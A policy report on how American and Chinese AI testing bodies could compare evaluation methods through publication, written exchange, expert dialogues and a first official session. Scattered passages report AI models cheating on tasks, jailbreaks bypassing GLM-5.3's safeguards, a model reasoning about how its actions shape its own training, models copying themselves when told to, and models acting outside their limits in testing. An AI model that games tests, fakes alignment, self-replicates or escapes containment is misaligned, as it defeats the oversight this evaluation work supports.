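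Scoring rules can matter even more than tools. In June 2026, METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, estimated the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could handle. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). The higher figure was beyond the range in which METR trusts its test. Because METR published the results under both rules, a reader in Beijing could understand them without contacting anyone.

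Many testers publish scores without the test records behind them. *Rollout Cards* (2026) audited 50 popular code repositories and found 37 discrepancies in reporting rules. It also rescored existing test records under different rules, which changed the ranking of some models. It recommends publishing the records along with the scores, but this would not be safe for many hacking tests.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that the gap is widest for the most important claims. When a developer reports that outside testers found its model gives no dangerous help with weapons, it almost never publishes the test procedure or the reason for its threshold. The paper advocates a rule at a major AI conference, and its reproducibility ratings are broad judgements. But it also cites an index on which developers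 averaged only 40 out of 100 for transparency in 2025.

One proposal is to have confidential reviewers examine material too dangerous to publish. That could work between an American developer and an American auditor, but CAISI could not show its weapons questions to a Chinese panel. An official exchange would therefore do little to fill the largest gap in the published evidence.

### Tests that changed after direct contact

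The best case for contact between governments is still the 2024 joint exercise, in which Singapore corrected a maths score after the teams compared code. METR's 2025 review of OpenAI's tests is more detailed.

OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous gpt-oss-120b could become if someone retrained it to cause harm. It sent METR and other reviewers a confidential draft, a description of the training data and records of earlier tests. The reviewers then met OpenAI's researchers to ask for clarification. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine.

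One step was to check ProtocolQA, a biology test, more thoroughly. An earlier OpenAI model had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, so the ProtocolQA result could affect whether OpenAI classed a model as high-risk. An earlier version of the test had overestimated models' performance. OpenAI fixed the test and reran all the models.

Most of this exchange was in writing, and the meeting mainly cleared up questions. The conditions were also unusually good. OpenAI had asked for the advice, limited the advice to changes it could make within 14 working days, and had METR sign a nondisclosure agreement. Even so, OpenAI did not tell METR its thresholds for high biological risk. CAISI would get less from a Chinese laboratory, and a nondisclosure agreement with a Chinese ministry would be almost impossible to enforce.

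Rivals can also learn by testing each other's models. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed. OpenAI (2025) reported that Anthropic's models did as well as OpenAI's o3 in one jailbreak test, once the testers allowed for errors by the automated grader. OpenAI also said the exercise gave it a chance to re-examine some of its own tests.

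OpenAI does not say it discovered the marking errors through a conversation with Anthropic. Running a familiar test on an unfamiliar model may have been enough to reveal them, and CAISI can do that without a meeting. Mutual testing is also hard to arrange. OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models in 2026, according to *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

### Failed methods, contacts and official standing

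One argument for a meeting is that testers rarely publish methods that failed, so a Chinese team might spend a month on a way of detecting cheating that CAISI has already abandoned. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The closest example is OpenAI's explanation to METR of why it had rejected some recommendations. Testers could instead describe their failures in a short document, which a security officer could review before release.

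Knowing whom to call would help each side. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* names nine American bodies or pairs of bodies with some role in frontier AI and finds that none is clearly responsible for model evaluation. China also has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks. The two governments could exchange names and telephone numbers by letter. A meeting might make people more willing to answer, but they would still need their superiors' permission to say anything useful.

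Official standing is harder to obtain through published research. CAISI's guidance comes from the US government, whereas a paper from the Shanghai AI Laboratory does not bind any Chinese ministry. If both governments agreed on what counts as a serious loss of control, officials could use that definition in the incident channel. Matching definitions in two research papers would not give them the authority to do so.

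Official contact has produced at least one commitment of this kind. In November 2024, six months after the Geneva talks, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. It is unclear whether those talks contributed. Because the agreement came from the presidents, it is evidence that political contact can produce such commitments, but only indirect evidence that meetings between testers can.

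A meeting can also show what the other government takes seriously. Some Chinese experts want to discuss testing. In May 2026, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University included evaluation methods and red-teaming in her proposals for mutual exchange, according to AI Safety in China. She is a scholar, so her support does not show what a ministry would approve. The choice of delegates would be better evidence. Sheehan explained in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that China's industry ministry does much of its technical work on AI through subordinate bodies such as CAICT. If Beijing sent CAICT's test engineers, Washington would learn that Beijing was willing to spend their time on the subject. Washington would also learn something if Beijing sent only diplomats, as it mostly did to Geneva.

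Finally, some results are too sensitive to publish. In July 2026 NIST began an evaluation programme that keeps its test data secret, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test*. Most unpublished material should stay out of an exchange between rivals, but one exception is a fault in software both sides use that could let an agent escape from a test network. Each side would want to know about such a fault before the public did, though a secure message would get the warning there faster than a meeting.

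### Publishing more and inviting comments

CAISI could get many of these benefits by publishing its methods in more detail, translating the most useful documents into Chinese and asking Chinese testers to comment. Chinese institutions could do the same in English.

The extra detail should help the other team both rerun a test and understand its score. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) distinguishes the information needed for each. A Chinese team might repeat a CAISI test exactly and still misunderstand what the test was for. *EvalCards* (2025) recommends stating the input conditions and the languages covered, which would be especially useful when one team tests in English and the other in Mandarin.

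NIST already has a procedure for comments. For an earlier outline of a testing standard, it accepted marked-up documents, lists and letters by email, and put them in the public record. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents findings on the reliability of AI agents in response to CAISI's consultation on its benchmark guidance. In August 2026 NIST invited comments from "all stakeholders" on a new evaluation framework, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026). A member of CnAISDA could respond to such an invitation without waiting for the two governments to arrange a meeting.

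A public record protects CAISI from accusations that it is running a secret channel. But it also discourages candour, since few laboratories would describe an embarrassing mistake in a letter that anyone can read. To discuss such mistakes, the two sides could use a private written exchange, in which named contacts send questions and their governments approve the answers.

The cases above suggest how the three routes compare, though the ratings are rough judgements:

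| | Publication | Private written exchange | Meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Staff time, review and translation | The same, for each question and answer | Travel, briefings and months of preparation |
| Leakage | Reviewers check every word, but anyone can read it | Reviewers check every word, and fewer people read it | Reviewers cannot check unplanned answers or private conversations |
| Speed | Immediate once published, but questions may go unanswered | Probably days or weeks per reply | Slow to arrange, then minutes per question |
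| Can achieve | Wide use of software, settings and marking rules | Corrections and explanations of particular scores | Agreed definitions, and answers to problems that letters have not solved |

Most questions about a particular test are best raised in writing first. For example, CAISI could ask the PACEbench team in one paragraph why its paper's text and table don't match on the firewall tasks. If three rounds of letters didn't settle it, the testers would have a good reason to meet and would know what to discuss.

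### A test for each agenda item

Before adding an item to the agenda, a planner should ask whether it would reach the other side without the meeting and whether anyone there would use it. If *p* is the chance that the information would arrive in time by another route, and *u* is the chance that the other side would use it, the chance that the meeting makes a difference is:

(1 − *p*) × *u*

OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, or 53%, which gives a starting point for *u*. A Chinese laboratory that had not asked for American advice would probably adopt fewer. Suppose *u* is 50% and the chance that a Chinese team would work out the cause of a disputed score without a meeting, *p*, is 20%. Discussing the score at a meeting then has a 40% chance of making a difference. But if a letter would settle the question in 70% of the remaining cases, *p* rises to 76% and the chance that the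 meeting makes a difference falls to 12%.

The figures are invented, but the same two questions sort real proposals quickly:

| Proposed item | Would it arrive without a meeting? | Would anyone use it? | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| An introduction to Inspect | Yes, the Shanghai laboratory has used it | Yes | Drop it |
| How to calculate error margins | Yes, CAISI has published a report on statistics | Probably | Send the report |
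| Why GLM-5.2 has two ExploitBench scores | Probably, if someone asks | Yes, by a team rerunning the test | Written question |
| Methods that failed | Probably not | Perhaps, if both sides run similar tests | Written list, then discussion |
| A shared definition of serious loss of control | Each side's proposal would, but an agreement would not | Yes, by officials running the incident channel | Meeting |

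Whoever proposes an item for exchange should be able to name the test or decision it could change. "Best practices", in Bessent's phrase, is too vague to meet this standard, but "whether an agent that looks up the answer has passed" is specific enough, since settling it could change a score. The standard applies only to items that are safe to share. A marking guide for biological weapons questions would meet it easily but should still stay off the agenda.

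## Exchange through researchers outside government

American and Chinese researchers outside government have discussed AI risks with each other since at least 2019, and some test each other's models. They don't need a summit or a treaty to do either. A planner therefore has to decide whether these researchers could compare testing methods before CAISI and CnAISDA do, or instead of them.

Dialogues between researchers outside government have so far produced agreed principles and a shared glossary, but there is no public record of a shared test. Most technical findings have come from researchers who obtained a foreign model and tested it themselves.

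### Dialogues between experts

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists from China and the West, including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* describes four meetings, each of which ended with a joint statement.

| Meeting | What the scientists called for |
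|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated research and policies to prevent unacceptable risks |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines against AI that can copy or improve itself, seek power, deceive its makers, or help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |
| Venice, September 2024 | Safety assurance for advanced models, and research on verifying safety claims |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Compulsory safety evaluations and red-teaming, monitoring before and after release, and red lines that others can verify |

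In Venice, the scientists came closest to a rule for testing. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. A model would need only limited testing below the threshold and much more above it.

A rule like this works only if testers measure ability in the same way. If the threshold were 55% and two teams scored the same model at 62% and 51%, only one team would demand rigorous testing.

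The Venice statement's idea of early warnings may have influenced Chinese practice. Two researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory signed the statement, and the next year the laboratory published its framework of red lines and yellow lines, in which yellow lines are early warnings. But the scientists acknowledged that they were building on developers' existing safety policies, so the laboratory could have taken the idea from those policies instead.

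After the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials. IDAIS reported that the officials in Beijing were enthusiastic, but it listed no similar meeting with American officials. The organisers planned a fifth dialogue for early 2026, but no public report shows that it took place.

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a separate series of talks on AI and national security since October 2019. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reports that the delegations have met in neutral countries, with funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo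 Foundation.

Their most concrete product is a glossary of AI terms, which they published in August 2024. Dong Ting, a participant from Tsinghua, told China Daily that the exercise was partly an effort to understand why the two sides define things differently. Testers could use the same approach for words such as *anquan*, which can mean safety or security.

The two institutions have not announced any agreement on testing. In the June collection, Xiao Qian, the deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, suggested that the two countries "support joint discussions on AI evaluation and safety testing" as a next step after almost seven years of talks. Dong separately argued for replicable third-party tests in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. These are individual participants' views, so an American planner could use them to find willing partners but not to claim that the group has agreed.

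CnAISDA's closed workshop in Shanghai on 18 July 2026 dealt more directly with testing. It was held during the World Artificial Intelligence Conference and focused on evaluation, standards and cooperation. A year earlier, CnAISDA had hosted the conference's first plenary session on AI safety, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*. Besides Yao and Xu Jia, the workshop's speakers were Xue Lan of Tsinghua, on assessing national AI capability, and his colleague Xu Wei, on safety benchmarks.

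More than 70 people attended, according to the Institute for AI International Governance. They included members of the American, British, Singaporean and other delegations to the conference, along with science officials from foreign embassies. The institute did not name the Americans or their employers, so it is unclear whether any of them tests models.

The participants also discussed mutual recognition of standards, under which one country would accept the other's standards or the results of tests based on them. That is far more ambitious than comparing methods. Even American and Singaporean testers at first got different scores on the same maths test, so American and Chinese testers should compare at least some scores before their governments promise to accept each other's results. The institute reported no agreement on recognition or on anything else about testing, and no joint test has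 been made public since.

CnAISDA has met many Americans but, as far as public reports show, not CAISI. The Institute for AI International Governance's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025) lists organisations represented at CnAISDA's first public event, in Paris in February 2025. The list includes Brookings, the Carnegie Endowment, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, but no US government body.

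### Joint reports and papers

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) is the most detailed text on evaluation that American and Chinese experts have written together. It came out of a meeting in Singapore on 18 and 19 May, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. They included staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta from the US side, and of Alibaba, Huawei, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory from the Chinese side. The list of contributors includes people from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes, but no one from CAISI.

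The contributors agreed on several points that matter to testers:

- An evaluation report should record the version of the system, its environment, the task, the elicitation procedure and the criteria for success. It should also explain how the observed behaviour relates to a real risk.
- The worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower limit on the harm a model could do.
- Testers should remove clues that reveal a test to the model, and watch for suspicious behaviour while the test is running.
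- Before releasing an open-weight model, developers should test what it can do after someone deliberately retrains it for harm.

The advice on reporting would solve some problems. If the Shanghai laboratory had fully stated its criteria for success on PACEbench, for example, readers would know whether a model could earn partial credit. But the contributors were setting research priorities, so they did not specify a number of attempts, a token limit or a marking rule. Two laboratories could therefore follow all the advice and still get scores that cannot be compared, although they could see why.

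The contributors named risk evaluations as one area where rivals could cooperate to their mutual benefit, citing Bucknall and colleagues. This overstates the evidence, because Bucknall and colleagues rated evaluations as riskier to share than protocols or verification methods.

A second joint work, the International AI Safety Report, reviews existing research. Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD each nominated a member of the advisory panel for the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Independent experts wrote the report and had full control of its contents, which do not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

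The report is most useful as a common reference. When Xiao argued for cooperation with Washington, she started from its findings on cyberattacks and biological risks, so an American reader could check her claims without relying on a Chinese source. But a review can only summarise tests that others have published, so it can't explain why two laboratories got different results on an unpublished one.

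The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, has a joint research project on frontier AI safety. Zeng Yi, one of CnAISDA's leaders, runs it with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. In March 2026, more than 50 experts from Chinese companies and universities, the OECD, UNESCO and elsewhere discussed the outline of the project's first report. The World Internet Conference named no American institution among those represented.

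The researchers planned to compare how different countries understand AI risks, publish their findings at the conference's 2026 summit in Wuzhen, and release a new report each year after that. An American tester might find the comparison useful for choosing topics. On the evidence so far, however, the project connects China with Europe or international organisations, so a planner should not count it as contact with the United States.

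Ordinary research papers are a larger channel. Bucknall and colleagues noted that American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, and remained so at the end of their data. Most American papers on AI safety still had no foreign co-author.

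These figures exclude 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so they predate CnAISDA and the latest American restrictions on research with China. They also cover AI safety in general, and they count a paper with Chinese and British co-authors once for each country. They show that many American and Chinese researchers knew how to work together, but not how many were working on evaluations.

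Joint research can also make AI more capable. Bucknall and colleagues gave the example of residual networks, which a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing introduced in 2015. The design greatly advanced deep learning everywhere, including in China. A joint paper on running agents for longer might also improve AI's capabilities, though one on margins of error is unlikely to.

### Testing foreign models

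In October 2026 Apollo Research, a London laboratory that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, published *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026). The paper reports that Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions would affect its own future training. Apollo's researchers noticed this while reading the records of their standard behavioural tests.

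In some cases the model reasoned that if it misbehaved now, training might reinforce the behaviour. Nobody had prompted it to think about this, and the tasks did not mention training or future models. Højmark and Newman called the pattern "update-aware reasoning". It worried them because a model with bad goals would need the same skill to fake good behaviour during training and so keep its goals. In their examples, though, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developer wanted.

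A Chinese laboratory could check this finding without contacting Apollo, but it would have to read enough records. If the reasoning appears in 1% of them, a team that read 100 records would have about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of finding no example, and could wrongly conclude that Apollo had made a mistake. It would need to read 299 records to have a 95% chance of finding at least one example.

Z.AI, the model's developer, knows which tasks it used in training, so it could tell Apollo whether the tests resembled them. Apollo cannot learn this from the model file. If the tests did resemble the training tasks, the model might just have been responding to a familiar situation. Apollo could ask Z.AI by letter, without involving any government.

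American companies also test Chinese models. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported for Anthropic that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3 in 64–100% of simulated attempts, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, the developer of GLM-5.3, so an independent laboratory should repeat the comparison. The tests of GLM-5.3 would be easy to repeat because its weights are open.

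Chinese researchers have tested American models too. In December 2024, Pan Xudong of Fudan University and his colleagues reported a test of whether Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 could copy themselves. They gave each model tools for running commands on a computer and told it to make a copy of itself. A trial counted as a success only if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Llama succeeded in 50% of its trials and Qwen in 90%. The Singapore Consensus cited the team's work as evidence on loss of control.

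The result does not show that either model could escape from its developer. The researchers had asked for the copy, and copying files on a machine the model already controls is much easier than breaking out of a guarded data centre. But testers in other countries can repeat the experiment because both models are open-weight.

The scientists at the Beijing meeting had named self-copying as a red line nine months before Pan's team published its tests of it, and Pan signed the Shanghai statement in July 2025. A dialogue can therefore draw attention to a danger that someone later measures, although Pan's team did not need an American partner to measure it.

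Newer American models are harder for Chinese researchers to study. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini, but these models are closed, so it cannot inspect their weights or retrain them. Developers of closed models also often show users only a summary of the model's reasoning. A Chinese team would struggle to study such a model the way Apollo studied GLM-5.3, because Apollo's evidence was in the reasoning itself.

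### What independent researchers cannot do

Researchers outside government generally cannot see CAISI's private tests or the NSA's classified one, which limits both what they can explain and what they can leak. An independent American tester can help a Chinese laboratory understand a score on a public benchmark, but cannot explain why CAISI got a different score on one of its secret benchmarks.

Company rules are a bigger obstacle for Chinese testers. American developers restrict access to their models from China, and a large evaluation can look like an attempt at distillation. On PACEbench, one model can take up to 80 steps on each of 17 tasks and 150 on each of the other 15, with five attempts at each task:

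5 × (17 × 80 + 15 × 150) = 18,050 steps

To the developer, this could look like a customer in China asking for thousands of hacking steps and saving every answer. The volume would be tiny compared with the billions of tokens in the American distillation advisory, but the developer might still close the account. A Chinese laboratory that used a reseller to avoid being cut off would be doing what the advisory condemned. Asking the developer for research access to one model for a fixed period would be better, although the developer could refuse.

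Funding and travel rules limit American scientists' work with Chinese researchers. The National Science Foundation's ban on work with restricted entities could prevent a grant holder from co-writing a paper with Chinese researchers, whereas private foundations paid for the Brookings–Tsinghua talks. Chinese researchers can also have difficulty getting visas. In 2020 President Trump barred entry to the United States for many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military. An organiser can check the current rules before inviting a Chinese team, or meet in a third country, as Brookings and Tsinghua did.

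Many of the Chinese participants are close to the state. Wei Kai and Hu Naying, who signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai, are officials at CAICT, which belongs to the industry ministry. The American delegations also have official connections. Colin Kahl, who led the American side in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, had been Biden's under secretary of defense for policy, as he recalled at a Brookings event in January 2025.

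These connections are one reason for the talks, but they work better on the Chinese side. Someone at CAICT can take an idea to the ministry that employs her, while a former American official has to persuade people in an administration that may distrust the one he served.

Experts may also have different priorities from governments. More than 1,500 written submissions preceded a UN dialogue on AI in the summer of 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Agreement among safety researchers is therefore poor evidence of what their governments will accept.

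Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told 玉渊谭天 that federal cooperation with China might be slow and that California could go first, building trust and a framework that others could adopt. Several leading developers are based in California, so the state could plausibly bring them to a meeting, but it could not represent CAISI or relax federal export rules.

### Should this channel lead?

The best argument for letting researchers go first is that they keep working when their governments are not talking. Xiao (2026) pointed out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two governments had gone more than two years without an official AI dialogue after May 2024. In that time, IDAIS scientists met twice, Pan's team tested an American model, and more than 100 people contributed to the Singapore Consensus.

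Experts can also spend more time on a problem than officials can. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that officials have little time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies. He added that experts can explore ideas while their governments keep "total deniability".

A sceptic would object that deniability lets Chinese institutions question American experts, learn how they think and show the world that foreigners attend their events, while Beijing promises nothing in return. CnAISDA can call itself China's safety institute and host foreign guests without running any test that CAISI could check. If this continues for years, Beijing will have less reason to accept official talks in which it might have to make commitments.

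This objection is partly right. After 14 rounds of one dialogue and four meetings of another, neither has led to an announced shared test. Ryan Hass, another American participant in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, said that progress is "very jagged" and that some meetings seem to achieve nothing. That is a fair description of diplomacy, but such uneven progress means a planner could wait a long time before learning whether a dialogue has failed.

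The complaint about access is weaker when the subject is a public test of an open-weight model. A Chinese laboratory that discusses such a test learns little that it could not download, and the American government has made no promises either. Americans also get much access without obligation, since anyone can download GLM-5.3 and publish its faults. The complaint is stronger when employees of OpenAI or Anthropic attend, because they may know unpublished ways of getting better performance from a model.

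Some experts would give the technical work to officials. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) proposed limiting the official dialogue to a modest exchange of technical best practices that excluded access to American models. They argued that each delegation should pair senior officials with technical experts, because the 2024 Geneva meeting had stalled when the two sides sent mismatched teams. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua also proposed regular discussions between officials and technical experts in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026).

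These proposals suit questions that need a government's answer, such as which incidents to report. They are less convincing for questions about a test score, because researchers can settle those sooner. On balance, independent researchers should lead on comparing public tests, and officials should lead on shared definitions and anything that commits a government.

Since neither side is obliged to follow through, the researchers can ask each other for work instead of promises. An American laboratory and a Chinese one could each agree to rerun one of the other's published tests on an open-weight model and publish the result by a fixed date. Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3's safeguards and Fudan's test of self-copying would be suitable. If the Chinese laboratory published nothing, the Americans would have lost a few weeks of work but no secrets, and CAISI would know not to rely on that laboratory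 as a partner.

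## Running a first official session

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, then did not meet on the subject again for more than two years. Several analysts who now propose technical talks start from what went wrong at the Geneva meeting.

American accounts mostly blame a mismatch between the delegations. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) says that Washington brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while Beijing brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander also described an American technical team, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, and said the discussion drifted into politics and trade. But they said the meeting was about military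 AI, so even the American accounts differ on its purpose.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* disputes the favorable account of the American delegation. It describes the delegation as generalist diplomats and National Security Council staff, and says the meeting badly lacked technical expertise.

China's foreign ministry gave a different account afterwards. It called the exchange professional and constructive, and said China had stated its firm opposition to American restrictions on its AI industry. It also listed the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator among the participants. Export controls were therefore one of Beijing's reasons to attend. If planners change only the guest list, so that both sides send engineers, the same argument about chips could recur.

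### What analysts have proposed

Research in 2025 dealt mainly with which subjects rivals could safely discuss. The 2026 proposals say more about the form of the talks.

| Proposal | On testing | Would leave out | Names CAISI or CnAISDA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer, May | How to test for extreme risks, including how to organise red teams | Prompts that extract sensitive data, specialist biology, chips in return for safety | Neither |
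| MacCarthy and Schonander, July | A regular exchange of testing protocols and red-teaming methods, with no bargaining | Export controls, Chinese access to American models, pressure on open models | Neither |
| Asia Society, 2026 | Evaluation channels between expert bodies, under political oversight | A single arms-control treaty | Both |
| Matt Sheehan of Carnegie, October | Tests for loss of control, models that recognise a test, and secure test environments | Binding limits on each side | Neither |
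| 玉渊谭天, September | Definitions of major risk and serious loss of control, but no exchange of methods | – | Neither |

Sheehan made his suggestions at a Brookings event reported in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The Chinese scholars Xiao Qian and Cai Cuihong have both proposed discussing evaluation, and Sun Chenghao wants officials and technical experts to meet regularly, but none of the three speaks for the Chinese government. Bessent has put pre-release model checks on the American agenda, but EconoTimes noted that China's public summary of the dialogue did not list them. American planners should therefore not assume that Beijing has accepted the subject.

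Two other pieces make a more general case for contact. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) expected little from the September summit but urged the leaders to start building channels they would need later. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, argued that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly.

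The main disagreement is over whether the two sides should negotiate. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and modestly constrain America's. MacCarthy and Schonander reject this and adopt Sheehan's idea of "parallel" action, in which each side improves its own tests without waiting for the other. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings audience that arms control was the wrong framework for now, partly because negotiators lack the data.

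Parallel action is the better model for a first session between testers. A Chinese laboratory that learns to report its scores properly benefits even if CAISI changes nothing, so neither side has a reason to withhold an improvement to bargain with.

### The mandate and the question

Officials from both governments should sign a mandate of about one page, in English and Chinese. It should name the institutions, the kind of model and the single question for discussion. It should state that nobody at the meeting can commit a government to anything.

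Choosing who signs is harder. The Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where few people have both power and knowledge of how to test models. It considers CAISI indispensable to serious talks on evaluation but a politically awkward diplomatic counterpart, because CAISI also assesses Chinese models.

The leaders of the existing AI dialogue could authorise the session and let the testers run it. Kyle Chan of Brookings stressed that official talks give Chinese participants a "green light from the top". But trade negotiators lead the dialogue, and they could also cancel the session.

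The American signatory should check that CAISI can keep the promises in the mandate. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. The Commerce Department replaced him with Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. In June, according to the Asia Society, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations. CAISI published two evaluations in July, but a similar order during an exchange could leave Chinese testers waiting for a report that CAISI is not allowed to release. The mandate should therefore include permission to publish the session's results.

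The Asia Society thinks chemical, biological and nuclear risks may be the easiest subject for a first session, because neither government wants such weapons to spread. It considers cyber talks particularly sensitive after Chinese operations against American infrastructure and the dispute over distillation.

Nuclear test questions are unsafe to share, even between countries that both fear nuclear weapons. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since April 2024 in a Top Secret environment, so its specialists could say very little to Chinese officials. Hacking tests are easier to discuss because many are already public.

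Secure test environments are another attractive subject, since both countries have had trouble with them. The German Marshall Fund lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot that acted outside their intended limits during training or testing in 2026. At Brookings, Sheehan asked how to build environments that would contain such models. But a detailed discussion of why an environment failed could also help someone design an agent that escapes, so it should wait until the two sides have completed something simpler.

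A good topic for the first session would be what a report of a hacking test must contain for another team to reproduce its score. Testers can make progress on this in two days using public material. Each laboratory can adopt the answer without a minister's approval, so it matters less if the experts in the session lack political authority.

### People and documents

Each side could send seven people: a senior official, three testers, a statistician, a security officer and an interpreter. A month before the session, the delegations should exchange short biographies that name the last evaluation each tester worked on. If nobody in one delegation has run a hacking test, the other side should ask for a new list of delegates or postpone the session.

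An official can also be too senior for a testers' session. MacCarthy and Schonander mentioned a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, to the AI dialogue, and advised Washington to match the Chinese side's political weight. That makes sense for the dialogue as a whole, but testers are unlikely to admit mistakes in front of such a powerful politician. The senior official at their session should be someone who can settle questions of procedure and will let the engineers talk.

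The American testers should not know the test results of unreleased models or the contents of the NSA's classified benchmark. The Asia Society doubts that the NSA should take part in the early rounds anyway. Beijing would have to draw up its own list of what its testers should not know, because showing the list to the Americans would defeat its purpose.

Singer wants the US government to work closely with AI developers so that the talks do not reveal the developers' intellectual property. Developers could review the American documents in advance. Their engineers should not attend the talks, because they know the secrets the review is meant to protect and their employers have commercial interests in how the US government tests models.

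Reviewers on each side should check the translations as well as the originals, because a mistranslated caveat can turn a cautious claim into a strong one. The two sides should exchange the approved documents three weeks before the meeting and send written questions a week later. After that, nobody should add slides, so that a last-minute improvement doesn't leak sensitive information. A team that then finds a mistake in its report must correct it aloud at the meeting, and reviewers should approve short wording for such corrections.

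### The shared model

Both teams need the same open-weight model, and three choices are reasonable. A Chinese model such as GLM-5.2 would interest the Americans most, but the session might look like an inspection of a Chinese product. An American model might make it look like an inspection of an American product. A model from a third country, such as one of France's Mistral models, would avoid both problems.

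The model also has to be good enough at hacking. If it solves two tasks out of 100, both teams will get a low score whatever they do, and they will learn almost nothing about their methods. Each team should privately try the proposed model on a few public tasks first. If the Mistral model solves too few, the teams could use one American model and one Chinese model instead, though this would double the amount of testing.

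Both teams should finish their runs before they travel, even though running agents at the meeting would be more exciting. An agent could fail there for a minor reason, such as a poor connection, and the testers would then be debugging it in front of the other delegation.

### Notes, publication and the joint record

Participants should be free to take notes on paper and report to their governments, but should not record the meeting or publicly attribute remarks to individuals. Each side should bring its own interpreter, and the interpreters should agree beforehand on a glossary that covers ordinary words such as "attempt" and "success" as well as difficult ones such as *anquan*. If one team counts a restarted run as a new attempt and the other does not, they will understand "three attempts" differently even when it is translated correctly.

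The best compromise is for the two sides to publish the finished reporting form and a short list of participating institutions, after both have had 30 days to object to specific sentences. Publishing everything would discourage testers from admitting mistakes, while total secrecy would prevent other laboratories from using the results and make the meeting look suspicious to legislators.

The joint record should list agreements, disagreements and unanswered questions separately. The disagreements are useful here, although diplomats usually try to remove them from a text. For example, the American team might count a solution found online as a failure while the Chinese team counts it as a success. Recording that difference would explain a gap in scores better than a sentence about the importance of reliable evaluation.

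Drafting this record could turn into the negotiation that MacCarthy and Schonander want to avoid. Where the two sides disagree, each should therefore write its own position in no more than two sentences, and the other side should not edit it.

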